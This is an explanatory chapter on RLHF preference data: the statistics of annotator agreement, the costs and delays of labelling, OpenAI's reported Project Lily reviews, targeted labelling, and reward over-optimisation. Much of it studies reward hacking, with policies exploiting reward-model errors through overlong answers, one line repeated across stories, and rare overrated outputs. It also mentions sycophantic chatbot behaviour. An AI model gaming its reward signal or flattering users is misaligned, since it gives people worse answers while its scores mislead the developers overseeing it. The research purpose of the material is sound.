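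Annotators often disagree. Ouyang and colleagues reported that the people who labelled InstructGPT's training data agreed with one another 72.6% of the time (±1.5 points), and that a separate group who had labelled none of it agreed 77.3% of the time (±1.3 points). Stiennon and colleagues compared summaries themselves and agreed with one another 73% of the time, while random choices would agree 50% of the time.

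An agreement rate gives a rough idea of how often a single label is right. Suppose that one answer in every pair really is better, and that each annotator picks it with the same probability p, independently of the others. Two annotators agree when both are right or both are wrong:

p² + (1 − p)² = 0.73

This gives p ≈ 0.84, so about one label in six is wrong. The obvious remedy is to ask three people and take the majority. The majority is right when all three are right or exactly two are:

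p³ + 3p²(1 − p) ≈ 0.93

Using three annotators instead of one cuts the error rate from 16% to 7% and triples the price. Five annotators would cut it to about 3% at five times the price of one.

Every assumption in this calculation can fail. The equation has a second solution, p ≈ 0.16, because people who are usually wrong in the same way agree as often as people who are usually right, and we can't tell which is the case from the agreement rate alone. If all the annotators favour the more confident answer whether or not it is correct, taking a majority vote makes their mistakes more consistent and doesn't correct them.

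The assumption that every pair is equally hard is also doubtful. Suppose instead that 46% of pairs are so easy that every annotator gets them right, while the other 54% are so close that annotators are in effect guessing at random. Two annotators then agree on all of the easy pairs and half of the others, which again comes to 73%. But a single label is now right only 73% of the time, and paying for three labels and taking the majority doesn't improve on that, because the majority of three random guesses is still right only half the time. Real data must lie between these two cases, so 0.93 is optimistic for three votes.

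Even where the first set of assumptions holds, a developer who can afford three labels usually does better to collect them on three different pairs. If certain knowledge of which answer in a pair is better counts as 1 bit, a label that is right 84% of the time carries about 0.36 bits. Three such labels carry 1.09 bits on three different pairs but only 0.71 on the same pair, even if the developer takes account of whether the vote was unanimous. A reward model learns from patterns across thousands of comparisons, so it can tolerate many individual mistakes as long as they aren't all in the same direction. Most of InstructGPT's comparisons came from one contractor each, which Ouyang and colleagues attributed to cost.

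Repeated judgements of the same item are more useful for testing than for training. A test set is small, and errors in its labels limit how accurate any reward model can appear to be. Developers can also use repeats to identify careless annotators and instructions that people read differently.

### Why the work takes weeks

A developer can't get useful preference labels within days of deciding to collect them, because it first has to find a supplier. Lambert compares this to getting scarce NVIDIA chips. Suppliers have limited capacity and tend to favor large accounts and well-known customers. Some have delivered what the contract specified only after the customer threatened legal or financial action.

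The developer and the supplier then have to agree on guidelines that define what "better" means for the task and settle awkward cases, such as whether a blunt correct answer beats a kind one with a small mistake, or whether a refusal is better than a partial answer. For InstructGPT, OpenAI screened its contractors with a test, trained them, and answered their questions in a shared chat room. The first batch usually turns up cases nobody had thought of, so the guidelines change and the annotators have to learn the new version.

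The developer needs its own software ready before the first delivery so that it can train a reward model on the new labels within days, see whether the policy improves, and tell the supplier what to change. Lambert says the aim is for the data to visibly improve the model by week four or five. A team new to RLHF may miss that target and still have to take the remaining deliveries, which compare answers from a model the team has little confidence in.

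Putting off the work doesn't necessarily help, since suppliers plan their workforces weeks or months ahead. Annotators with mathematics or programming skills are in such demand that buyers have to reserve their time weeks in advance.

As models improve, they make fewer of the mistakes a general reader would notice, so a larger share of the remaining mistakes take a specialist to find. Almost anyone can tell that a rambling reply is worse than a clear one. But if two answers to a tax question are both fluent and confident, and one relies on a rule that no longer applies, an annotator without tax training can only judge the prose. Specialists are scarcer than general annotators, take longer over each answer and can usually earn good money elsewhere.

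Confidentiality can shrink the pool of annotators further. Xu, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025) point out in *RLTHF*, a paper mostly from Microsoft, that a company adapting a model to its own documents may not let outsiders read them. Only its own specialists, who have other jobs, can then do the annotation.

### How labels go out of date

A comparison between two answers becomes less relevant over time, though no less accurate, because the policy stops giving answers like the ones people judged.

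The model in the earlier example can give only a vague, a decent or an excellent answer, with starting probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. If it writes two answers to a prompt, one will be vague and the other decent 36% of the time, so a label ranking decent above vague is very useful. At β = 0.25, the best policy gives the vague answer about 0.2% of the time and the decent one about 5%, so that pairing occurs in only about one of every 5,000 pairs. The label is still correct, but the developer now needs to know which of two excellent answers is better, and nobody has compared those.

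Developers therefore try to collect *on-policy* comparisons, which compare answers from the current model. Anthropic did this in its weekly rounds, and Touvron and colleagues gathered comparisons from the latest version of Llama 2's chat model before each new round of training. Lambert notes that people use "on-policy" loosely for preference data, so it can also cover answers from a closely related model in the same family.

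The standard annotators apply can change, as well as the policy. Ouyang and colleagues asked annotators to put helpfulness to the user first when labelling InstructGPT's training data, but truthfulness and harmlessness first in the final evaluations. Annotators would presumably have made some of the earlier choices differently under the later rule. If a company decides its chatbot is too flattering, every old comparison in which the flattering answer won may likewise be out of date.

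Slow collection is a bigger problem because preference data goes out of date as the model changes. In a six-week contract, a developer that trains a new policy in week three must either keep collecting judgments of the old policy's answers for three more weeks or switch models halfway through. Example answers for supervised fine-tuning stay useful longer, because they show the model what to write and don't depend on what it would have written. Lambert says buying them is less time-sensitive for this reason.

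### Project Lily

In September 2026, 404 Media reported from leaked documents that OpenAI was hiring hundreds of contractors to read real ChatGPT conversations, then rate and criticise the replies (Cox, 2026, *Inside 'Project Lily'*). OpenAI called the work Project Lily internally. Anthropic told Cox that it also uses human review to improve its models.

The reviewers' work costs more than $50 an hour, and they mostly correct ChatGPT's manner. They check whether it answered the question, and look for flattery, condescension, emojis and stock "AI-speak". They also flag replies in which it talks as though it were a person, for example by claiming to cook for a living or to know how the user feels. According to Tech Times UK, they don't grade factual accuracy beyond obvious mistakes, which suggests that other teams do. One reviewer called the job "very rote" and said the rules kept changing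 and often contradicted each other, which are common problems in labelling projects.

Real conversations are valuable because they contain what users actually ask, which contractors can only guess at, but they also contain things users wouldn't tell a stranger. The reviewers don't see usernames, but they can see a summary of the user's stored "memories", which sometimes indicates what the person has used ChatGPT for and where they may live (Constantin, 2026, *Hundreds of contractors are reportedly reading real ChatGPT conversations*). OpenAI runs a filter to remove personal details, but acknowledges that it can miss uncommon identifiers and make other mistakes.

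The dispute is mainly about whether OpenAI told its users. Cox asked the company where it had done so, and it pointed to a help page only after the article came out. There, OpenAI states that authorised staff and outside service providers may access conversations to improve its models unless the user has opted out, and that it may send selected content out for "data annotation". OpenAI explains on another page that opting out applies only to new conversations. The information is public, but users have to look for it. Someone who works with the prompts told Cox they doubted that users imagined a contractor reading their chats.

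Constantin argues that European law requires OpenAI to inform people when it collects their conversations. She cites a September 2025 ruling by the EU's Court of Justice, in a case about a different organisation, that this duty doesn't depend on whether the recipient of the data can identify anyone. If she is right, OpenAI must tell people about the reviewers even if it hides usernames from them. This doesn't settle whether a help page is enough. Two ChatGPT users have also filed a proposed class action alleging that OpenAI misled them about the privacy of their chats, according to Law360's *OpenAI Users Say 'Strangers' Review Millions Of Private Chats*.

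Eight days after the first article, 404 Media published a second, about annotators who had used AI to do their work. For *People Training OpenAI's AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI*, Cox (2026) interviewed three contractors from various OpenAI projects, the largest of which can involve more than 10,000 people. He did not link the cheating to Project Lily in particular. Two of the three said people had lost their work for using AI. One admitted using it and shared what they presented as a termination letter. Mercor, which had employed two of the three, said it forbids the practice and immediately removes anyone it catches. Nobody has published a count, so the share of affected labels is unknown.

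Catching annotators who use chatbots adds another layer of paid work. OpenAI uses some contractors to check others. These reviewers are instructed in an internal document not to use AI-detection software, because it is unreliable. They look instead for repeated words, typical AI punctuation and suspiciously quick work. They are also told not to explain their suspicions to the person concerned, who could then hide the signs better. If an annotator passes off a chatbot's choice as their own, the developer has paid a human wage for a judgement it could have bought from a model for a small fraction of the price.

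A fourth contractor, who had worked for several AI companies, told Cox that they sometimes chose answers at random and sometimes chose the worst one on purpose. If honest labels are right 84% of the time and 10% of all labels are random, overall accuracy falls to about 81%. If those 10% are instead deliberate choices of the answer the labeler thinks is worse, it falls to about 77%. A reward model can still learn from either set of labels, but the developer needs more of them to get the same result.

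### Sending only the hard cases to people

One way to save money is to have people label only the response pairs that need human judgment. In reinforcement learning from targeted human feedback (RLTHF), a general-purpose model first labels every pair by following brief written instructions. The developer then trains a reward model on those labels and sorts the pairs by how strongly the reward model's scores support each label.

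Suppose the AI judge preferred A to B in each of three pairs. In the first, the trained reward model scores A far above B. The label fits the general pattern, so it is probably right and the developer keeps it. In the second, the scores are nearly equal or slightly favour B, so the developer sends the pair to a person. In the third, the reward model scores B far above A, even though it was trained on the opposite label. That label conflicts with what the model learned from all the others, so the developer reverses it without human review.

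The next reward model trains on the human labels and the most reliable AI labels, and the cycle repeats. At first, Xu and colleagues left out many of the doubtful pairs in the middle, then included more as the labels improved. They also included each human label four times, because otherwise the far more numerous AI labels outweighed the human ones.

The method was tested on Anthropic's dialogues, with 161,000 training pairs, and on OpenAI's Reddit summaries, with 93,000. The table shows how accurate the labels from the AI judge, GPT-4o, were and how accurate the reward model was after targeted human labelling.

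| Data | Share of pairs with human labels | GPT-4o alone | With targeted labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dialogues | 6% | 74.7% | 89.6% |
| Summaries | 7% | 78.8% | 88.0% |

Most of the improvement came from choosing which pairs to label. Each targeted label raised accuracy about 16 times as much as a label on a randomly chosen pair for the dialogues, and about 5 times as much for the summaries. Without human labels, the cycle's accuracy stayed at around 75%.

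Xu and colleagues then used the improved labels to train language models with DPO. In dialogue, an AI judge preferred the resulting model's answers to those of a model with only supervised fine-tuning 58.1% of the time, compared with 55.7% for a model trained with DPO on labels that supposedly all came from people. For summaries, the figures were 62.3% and 60.2%.

The weak point is that the "human" labels were not collected for the experiment. The team trained a reward model on all the existing human labels, then reversed the labels that contradicted its predictions, which affected 25% of the dialogues and 20% of the summaries. They treated the corrected labels as the truth, both to simulate a person answering a hard case and to measure accuracy. The reversal seems to have removed real mistakes, since DPO did better on the corrected dialogue labels than on the originals (55.7% against 51.0%).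 But the simulated annotators relied on a cleaning step that used 100% of the human labels. A developer starting from nothing would have to send the hardest pairs to real people, who make the most mistakes on those pairs.

So the 93–94% saving applies under favourable conditions. If each hard pair needed three real annotators, labelling 6% of the pairs would take as many judgements as labelling 18% once. That would still be a large saving, though hard pairs also take longer to read. Each extra round also adds a wait for annotators to answer, and Xu and colleagues recommend about two batches because using more brought little benefit.

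### The case that human data is cheap

These costs may be modest for a large developer. Reinforcement learning for Beam, the model in Lambert's lecture, took about 7 million chip-hours, which would cost $14 million at an assumed $2 per chip-hour. A $500,000 labelling contract would add less than 4% to that. Better labels would pay for themselves if they saved even two days of wasted training.

A bad model can do harm that far outweighs the cost of feedback. OpenAI had to withdraw an update in 2025 because it flattered users, and Cox notes lawsuits alleging that the sycophancy of one of the company's models contributed to several suicides. Suppose Project Lily employs 500 people full time at $50 an hour. Their wages come to $50 million a year, or less than six cents for each of ChatGPT's more than 900 million weekly users. Few people would consider that too much to spend on making a chatbot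 less sycophantic.

This is a good argument against saving money on labels at a company of OpenAI's size. It is less useful to a university or small company, where a $500,000 contract may exceed the whole computing budget. Lambert says that many teams new to RLHF skip human data and use AI feedback or a ready-made reward model. In 2026 he knew of no open model whose developer had released all its human preference data along with the methods for collecting it, so newcomers can't simply reuse what others have paid for.

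Money also doesn't buy much speed or coverage. At five minutes per conversation, those 500 reviewers would get through 12 million conversations a year. If each weekly user had only one conversation a week, they would review about one in 4,000. That is enough to detect a common fault, such as using too many emojis. A fault that appears in one conversation in a million would come up about 12 times in the year, spread across hundreds of reviewers, and by then OpenAI would probably have replaced the model.

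## Why pushing the learned score too far makes the model worse

The reward model is unreliable on answers unlike those the annotators judged, even when it has been trained on a large set of comparisons. Reinforcement learning favours the answers that score highest, which include good answers and answers that the reward model overrates. Early in training, most of the rise in score reflects better answers. If training goes on long enough, the score keeps rising while the answers get worse, which researchers call reward over-optimisation.

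### How selection favours errors

Suppose the reward model's score for an answer is its true quality plus a random error, and that the error varies as much as quality does. Among answers that score 3 points above average, the average quality is then only 1.5 points above average. Some of these answers scored well because they were good and others because the error was in their favour. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, give the general rule for normally distributed quality and error:

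real share of the apparent gain = variance of quality / (variance of quality + variance of error)

This effect only makes gains smaller than they look. An answer that scored 6 points above average would still be 3 points better than average, so a higher score would still mean higher quality on average. Quality falls only if the score's errors get worse as the policy moves away from the answers people judged.

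Length is a familiar example. Suppose annotators compared answers of 50 to 300 words and usually preferred the longer one because it covered more. The reward model learns to score longer answers higher, which was right for those answers. Reinforcement learning then produces 900-word answers, longer than any the annotators saw, and the reward model scores them higher still. Gao and colleagues saw policies write very long answers where a short one would have been better. They think failures on unfamiliar answers account for most of the decline in quality. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) likewise describes over-optimisation as the combined effect of many such exploits.

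Gao and colleagues illustrate the process with one question, "What is full of holes but still holds water?" They drew up to 30,000 answers from a language model and used a very small reward model, with 12 million parameters, to pick the best of the first n answers. A much larger reward model, standing in for human judgement, also scored each chosen answer.

| n | Winning answer | Small model's score | Large model's score |
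|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A ramble about mussels and clams | −0.19 | −0.52 |
| 10 | A sponge | 0.23 | 0.48 |
| 30 | Something used for stirring liquid | 0.65 | −0.15 |
| 100 | A tornado | 0.90 | −0.34 |
| 3,000 | A bore hole drilled into rock | 0.90 | 0.27 |
| 30,000 | A pothole | 0.95 | 0.55 |

The right answer wins at n = 10 but not at any larger n, because larger samples contain more wrong answers that the small model scores too highly. The large model is also imperfect, since it scores the pothole slightly above the sponge. Scores for a single question fluctuate like this, but averages over many questions follow a smooth curve.

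### A large model in place of the annotators

To find where quality starts to fall, researchers have to measure it at many points in many training runs, and reliable measurements from people would take a huge number of comparisons. Gao and colleagues instead simulated the annotators with InstructGPT's 6-billion-parameter reward model, treating its scores as the true, or "gold", reward. They used this gold model to label 100,000 pairs of answers, always marking the higher-scoring answer as preferred. They then trained proxy reward models with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters on 90,000 of those labels and kept the rest for testing.

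They then optimised against each proxy, using best-of-n in some experiments and PPO in others, and tracked the gold reward along the way. In nearly all the PPO runs they set the KL penalty to zero, so nothing but PPO's own limit on each update held the policy back. The gold reward rose and then fell. With d as the square root of the KL divergence from the initial policy, and the initial policy's reward set to 0, two formulas fitted the curves well:

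best-of-n: gold reward = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: gold reward = d(α − β log d)

The constant α mostly reflects how fast the gold reward rises at first, and β how strongly the proxy's errors reduce it. This β is different from the one that sets the KL penalty. Both constants depend on the proxy. The team chose the best-of-n formula using data up to n = 1,000, then found that it still held up to n = 60,000. The formula for reinforcement learning can't be right very close to zero, where it implies an infinitely steep rise, but the alternatives fitted worse.

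The table shows values of both curves for α = 1, with β = 0.4 for reinforcement learning and β = 0.25 for best-of-n. These constants are illustrative.

| d | KL divergence | Gold reward, reinforcement learning | Gold reward, best-of-n | n required |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1.00 | 0.75 | 6 |
| 2 | 4 | 1.45 | 1.00 | 147 |
| 3 | 9 | 1.68 | 0.75 | 22,000 |
| 4 | 16 | 1.78 | 0.00 | 24 million |
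| 4.48 | 20 | 1.79 | – | – |
| 8 | 64 | 1.35 | – | – |
| 12.18 | 148 | 0.00 | – | – |

For reinforcement learning, the curve peaks where log d = α/β − 1, which is 1.5 here, so d is about 4.5. By d = 12.2 the policy has lost everything it gained. A developer watching only the proxy reward would think training was going very well. In the experiments, that reward eventually grew roughly in proportion to d, so at d = 12.2 it would be nearly three times as high as at d = 4.5.

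Best-of-n peaks at d = α/2β, which is 2 here. Reaching that peak takes about 147 answers per question, using KL = log n − (n − 1)/n. Losing the whole gain would take 24 million answers per question, so the computation required usually stops a developer long before that. Reinforcement learning has no such limit, because each update starts from the policy that the last one produced.

Gao and colleagues found that PPO used far more KL divergence than best-of-n, both to raise the gold reward and to lower it, so the same divergence doesn't mean the same amount of optimisation in both methods. The two methods looked more alike when the team plotted gold reward against proxy reward, although PPO reached a higher peak.

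The simulation measures how far the proxy departs from the labels, so it doesn't account for annotators who choose the wrong answer. The decline also occurs outside simulation. Stiennon and colleagues saw it when people judged over-optimised summaries, and Meta's failed model version V12 is a case from a live product.

### Bigger reward models and more labels

Larger proxies did better. For reinforcement learning, Gao and colleagues could use the same α for every size of proxy, while β fell smoothly as the proxy grew. In the worked example, a small drop in β, from 0.4 to 0.3, moves the peak from a KL divergence of 20 to 106 and raises the peak gold reward from 1.79 to 3.09.

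More labels also helped, but only above a threshold. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, proxies of every size predicted the gold model's choices barely better than chance. Training for four passes over the same 2,000 comparisons didn't help, but one pass over 8,000 different ones did substantially better. So a developer can't make up for missing labels by training longer on the labels it has.

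Policy size made surprisingly little difference to over-optimization. The team tested only two sizes, 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters. The larger policy started from a higher gold reward and gained less, but both peaked at almost the same KL divergence and had nearly the same gap between proxy and gold reward.

Gao and colleagues found no neat formula for the effect of data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, propose one:

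achievable gain ∝ √(the smaller of log M and K)

One paper treats training as a selection problem. A set of M comparisons covers at most 2M different answers and gives no information about any others. If quality is normally distributed, the best of 2M random answers is on average at most √(2 log 2M) standard deviations above the mean, and no training method can be expected to do better. Even if every comparison is relevant to every prompt, this limit is 3.9 standard deviations for a thousand comparisons and 5.4 for a million, so collecting a thousand times as many comparisons raises it by less than 40%.

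The formula also suggests letting the policy diverge by roughly log M. A much lower limit wastes some of the labels, and a much higher one risks over-optimisation. The limit should therefore only about double when the number of labels goes from a thousand to a million.

Aouad and colleagues tested the effect of M with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and proxies based on Alibaba's open Qwen3 models. They trained the proxies on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons, then used best-of-n with up to 8,192 answers to each of 128 new prompts. For the smallest proxy, √(log M) explained 99.2% of the variation in peak gold reward, log M explained 99.0%, and a straight line in M explained 57.1%. The two logarithmic forms were too close to tell apart in that experiment, but the square root fit the larger proxies better. The pattern held when the team added random noise that changed a third of the labels.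 The team only selected or reweighted existing answers, and nobody has yet tested the pattern with human labels or by training a policy.

### Over-optimisation without a reward model

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues, 2024) found the same rise and fall with DPO, even though DPO trains the policy directly on comparisons, without a separate reward model. The paper tested DPO and two related methods, IPO and SLiC, on the Reddit summaries, with models of 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters and seven strengths of KL penalty. The gold reward was the rate at which GPT-4 preferred the models' summaries to human-written ones.

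Quality improved and then declined as the penalty weakened and divergence grew. With the weaker penalties, models often did best a quarter of the way through a single pass over the training data and got worse for the rest of it. The formula for reinforcement learning also fitted these curves, although a quadratic in d fitted about as well. The smallest model drifted furthest and declined almost at once. IPO, whose loss aims for a fixed margin between the two answers, was the least affected, and its largest model showed little or no decline.

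This happens because comparisons leave most of the policy undetermined. Suppose a model can give three answers to a prompt, all equally likely at first. One annotator preferred A to B, another preferred B to A, and nobody saw C. The DPO loss depends only on the probability of A relative to B, and the two labels cancel out, so the loss is lowest whenever A and B are equally likely. It is therefore the same whether the probabilities of A, B and C are 50%, 50% and 0% or 1%, 1% and 98%, so training can produce a model that almost always gives the unjudged answer C.

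This can happen even when the labels don't conflict. If A and B both start at 10%, training can lower A to 5% and B to 1%. The loss improves because A is now five times as likely as B, but 14 points of probability have gone to other answers. In a small artificial problem with a single comparison, Rafailov and colleagues saw all three methods move probability to sequences that weren't in the data. With language models, they found that quality improved while the probability of the preferred answers fell somewhat, and declined only when it fell too far.

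A DPO model's training loss and its accuracy at ranking pairs of answers had little or no relation to the quality of what it wrote. Correcting for length, which DPO is known to exploit, changed the curve but didn't remove the decline, and may have made it worse.

### A more accurate judge can train a worse model

Experiments with newer models also show that a model that judges well doesn't necessarily train another model well. Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, trained Qwen3 models to write stories, using other Qwen3 models as judges. The judges read two stories and named the better one, some immediately and others after writing out their reasoning. The gold judge had 32 billion parameters and was trained on 21,000 pairs of Reddit stories to pick the one with more votes in each pair.

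At every size, reasoning judges agreed with the gold judge on a fixed set of human-written stories more often than judges that answered immediately did. But in seven of eight matched settings, the judges that answered immediately produced the policy with the higher peak gold rating. When the reasoning judge and the policy each had 4 billion parameters, the policy's gold rating rose to 803 and then fell to 501. On the usual Elo scale, that drop means the gold judge would prefer a story from the policy at its peak about 85% of the time. By the end of that fall, a policy trained with an untrained reasoning judge had overtaken it, at 542.

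A version of the same judge from partway through its training also produced a better policy than a later version did, even though the earlier one agreed with the gold judge less often (79.2% of the time versus 82.3%). Agreement on a fixed test set isn't enough to choose a judge, because the policy soon writes stories unlike those in the test. The experiment doesn't show that reasoning is the cause, since the team also trained the two kinds of judge with different methods.

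Larger judges generally helped, even when they were larger than the policy. Under a reasoning judge, larger policies declined sooner. The 8-billion-parameter policy peaked around step 130, the 4-billion-parameter policy around step 320, and the smaller ones near the end of the 460 steps. A developer therefore can't tune the length of training on a small model and reuse it on a large one. This doesn't contradict Gao and colleagues, who compared policies by divergence rather than by step.

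One policy also earned a high gold rating despite an obvious fault: 94% of its stories began with the same line. A judge that sees only two stories at a time can't tell that thousands of others open the same way. A different and much larger Qwen3 model compared the two kinds of policy and preferred stories from those trained by the quick judges in 42 of 80 cases, which is too near half to confirm the original ranking. The gold judge also answers without reasoning, so it may share some of the quick judges' preferences.

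### When a small KL divergence is no protection

The KL penalty rests on the idea that a policy close to the reference model can't do much harm. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, prove that whether this holds depends on how rare extreme errors in the learned score are. A quantity is *light-tailed* if extreme values become rarer at least exponentially fast, and *heavy-tailed* if they become rarer more slowly than any exponential. Human height is light-tailed, while personal wealth is heavy-tailed, so one billionaire can greatly raise a town's average wealth.

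Suppose a policy raises its average reward by producing answers with a reward above t more often, until their probability is 10/t. These answers then contribute about 10 points to the average, whatever t is. The resulting KL divergence from the reference model depends on how rare such answers were in that model. In the table, the probability that the reference model's answer has a reward above t is 1/t² in the heavy-tailed case and e^(−t) in the light-tailed case.

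| Reward above | How often the policy gives such answers | KL divergence, heavy tail | KL divergence, light tail |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10% | 0.60 | 9.7 |
| 1,000 | 1% | 0.08 | 9.9 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.001% | 0.00015 | 10.0 |

With a light tail, the gain always requires about 10 units of divergence. With a heavy tail, the required divergence shrinks towards zero as the policy picks rarer and more extreme answers. In the last row, the policy behaves like the reference model 99,999 times out of 100,000 and gives a vastly overrated answer the other time. Its average reward is much higher and its divergence is negligible, but it is no more useful than the reference model. Kwa and colleagues call this "catastrophic Goodhart". No positive β prevents it, because the policy can increase the reward without limit while keeping the penalty arbitrarily small.

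If the errors are light-tailed and independent of quality, and quality has no upper limit, the best policy's true quality rises without limit as β falls towards zero.

Kwa and colleagues then looked for heavy tails in two open reward models, with 1.4 and 7 billion parameters. The scores of 16,000 answers written by a chat model were roughly normally distributed, and so light-tailed. For random strings of tokens, it was less clear whether the larger model's scores were light-tailed. The team also searched for the strings whose scores from this model were most inflated. A policy that produced the best of these 1% of the time would diverge by 13.35 and gain less than 0.03 in reward. So these reward models don't seem to allow the exploit in the theorem, where a policy gains a large reward with little divergence.

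That is reassuring about two models from 2023, but the guarantee for light tails assumes that errors are independent of quality, and Kwa and colleagues think real errors probably aren't. Over-optimisation in the other experiments fits that view, since quality declined without any sign of heavy tails. The theorem shows that a bad policy exists, but training might never find it, because an answer that the reference model gives once in a trillion attempts won't come up for reinforcement learning to reward.

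A developer can guard against heavy tails by capping the reward. *Catastrophic Goodhart in RL with KL penalty*, an online post by Kwa, suggests limiting how much more likely the policy can make any answer. With a limit of 100 times, answers that started at one in a trillion can rise only to one in ten billion, which is far too rare to affect the average.

### Stopping early and penalising drift

The simplest remedy is to stop training near the peak. In the worked example, any KL divergence between 9 and 36 gives a gold reward within about 6% of the maximum, so the stopping point doesn't need to be precise. But that range is hard to find, because the proxy reward keeps rising through it and its location changes with the reward model, the data and the training method.

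A developer without a gold model has to ask people to compare successive versions of the policy. Suppose annotators prefer the earlier version 55% of the time. By the standard formula, the developer needs about 780 comparisons for an 80% chance of detecting this preference. At the $4.17 estimated earlier for comparing two everyday answers, the wages come to roughly $3,300. If the true rate is 52%, the developer needs about 4,900 comparisons and $20,000. A large company could afford one such check, but the labelling takes days, and a developer would want to check several versions in each run.

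Gao and colleagues found that a KL penalty acted like early stopping in their PPO runs. Training levelled off sooner, but the gold reward at any given divergence was the same as without the penalty. They warned that this result might depend on their settings. The result suggests that a developer who uses a penalty still has to find the right stopping point, by choosing the right β.

Setting the penalty β too high also limits how much the policy can improve. Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, prevented over-optimisation of a single reward model with a penalty of 0.2, but the final policy was noticeably worse than one trained with a better method. In one of Raychev and colleagues' experiments, reducing the penalty from 0.1 to 0.002 raised the peak gold rating from 357 to 1,122. The policies with stronger penalties had stayed so close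 to the starting model that they had little chance to improve.

Poor labels make this dilemma worse, because a weak penalty lets the policy learn the labels' mistakes and a strong one prevents it from learning much at all. *Iterative Label Refinement Matters More than Preference Optimization under Weak Supervision* (2025) proposes using comparisons to improve the supervised training data instead. Evaluators compare each example answer in that data with a new one from the model. The developer keeps the better of the two and retrains the model from scratch on the improved examples. The model can change a great deal without being trained to maximise a learned score. The method did better than DPO both with simulated evaluators and with people working under time pressure.

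### Several reward models instead of one

An ensemble uses disagreement between reward models as a sign that a high score may be a mistake. Coste and colleagues trained five reward models on the same comparisons, varying only the random starting values of the final layer and the order of the data. They combined the five scores by taking the mean, by taking the lowest, or by subtracting a penalty for disagreement from the mean:

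score = mean − λ × variance

Suppose the five models score an ordinary good answer 1.0, 1.1, 0.9, 1.0 and 1.0. An odd answer that exploits a flaw in the first model gets 4.0, 0.4, 0.5, 0.6 and 0.5.

| Answer | Mean | Lowest score | Mean minus penalty (λ = 0.5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary good answer | 1.0 | 0.9 | 1.00 |
| Answer that exploits one model | 1.2 | 0.4 | 0.22 |

The mean still rewards the exploit. The two cautious scores don't, because an answer has to convince all five models to do well.

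Coste and colleagues copied Gao's set-up with open models and a 7-billion-parameter gold model, and in some experiments reversed 25% of the labels to imitate disagreement between annotators. In best-of-n with up to 12,500 answers, neither cautious score showed any over-optimisation, while the mean did when the labels were noisy. Final gold reward was about 30% higher than with a single reward model when the labels were clean, and up to about 75% higher when they were noisy. With PPO, the cautious scores reduced over-optimisation, and adding a small KL penalty of 0.01 eliminated it. A single reward model required a penalty 20 times as large. The benefit remained with larger reward models and more data.

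*A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF* (2026) uses the term *pessimism* for the underlying principle that training should use a lower reward when the reward model's score for an answer is uncertain. The paper proposes a single model that predicts a range of possible rewards, which would remove the need to run several. *Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution* (2026) adapts the worst-case rule to DPO, using several trained policies in place of the reward models.

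Pessimism fails when all the models make the same mistake. If all five learned from the same annotators that confident answers are better, they will all give a confident falsehood a high score. *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (Afrin and Shihab, 2026) shows that no analysis of the models' scores alone can reveal such an error, because an excellent answer would produce the same scores. The developer needs outside evidence to tell the two cases apart.

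They also calculate how many independent judges an ensemble is worth. For J judges whose errors are equally large and have an average correlation of ρ:

effective number = J / (1 + (J − 1)ρ)

In Afrin and Shihab's tests, panels of four reward models were worth only about 1.5 independent ones. By the formula, that implies an average correlation of about 0.56, at which even an unlimited number of reward models would be worth no more than 1.8 independent ones. They cite a 2023 study by Eisenstein and colleagues, which found that ensembles helped more when their members already differed before reward-model training, though every member still missed some of the same faults. Pretraining a separate model costs far more than another round of fine-tuning, so the cheaper ensembles are also the most likely to share errors.

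In another of Afrin and Shihab's tests, a very small language model wrote 32 answers to each school mathematics problem in a set, and reward models' scores were used to choose one. The answer with the highest average score from five reward models was correct for 10% of the problems, compared with about 7% for a typical single model. None of the more elaborate ways of combining the scores was reliably better than simple averaging. Around 40% of the problems had a correct answer among the 32, but the answer chosen by averaging was wrong for most of these.

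### Fresh labels

Collecting new comparisons as the policy changes deals with the cause more directly. Gao and colleagues used their formula to estimate the benefit. Suppose a developer covers a total distance d in k equal rounds and trains a new reward model before each one. If α and β stay the same and the distances add up, the final gold reward is

d(α − β log d + β log k)

With the earlier constants and d = 12.18, a single round ends with a gold reward of 0. Splitting the same d across four rounds gives each about 3.05, where the curve is still rising, so each round gains 1.69, for a total of 6.8. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that the formula can't keep holding as rounds are added, because it would then predict unlimited improvement.

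Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, tested four rounds of RLHF with a 7-billion-parameter gold model, a 410-million-parameter policy and even smaller reward models. In the first round, the gold reward fell below its starting level beyond a KL divergence of about 200. After further rounds it stayed positive, and the gap between proxy and gold reward narrowed. Improvement slowed after the third round, and some over-optimisation remained after the fourth with every method they tried.

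Old labels remained useful even though they compared answers the policy no longer gave. Training each new reward model on all the comparisons so far worked better than using only the latest ones, or a sample of the same size drawn from every round. Averaging the reward models from different rounds saved some computing but worked less well than keeping all the data, except with larger reward models.

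The starting point for each new policy mattered just as much. Restarting from the supervised model every time, as Bai and colleagues did at Anthropic, gave the best results. When each new policy started from the previous one instead, the policy over-optimised again in the second round, and its average gold reward never rose above zero in the third or fourth. Its answers had become too uniform for further training to find better ones. Starting each new policy partway between the previous policy and that policy's starting point allowed some recovery, but not from the worst cases.

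This weakens the optimistic formula, which assumes that each round can build on the distance covered by the last. A developer who restarts each round gets a better reward model but has to cover the same distance again and needs new labels every time. Wolf and colleagues got labels from the gold model for 1,000 prompts at a time, without the weeks of waiting that human labels involve.

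## When the people judging are mistaken or disagree

Over-optimisation occurs because the reward model departs from the annotators' judgements. Even if the reward model reproduced those judgements perfectly, training would still teach the policy the annotators' mistakes.

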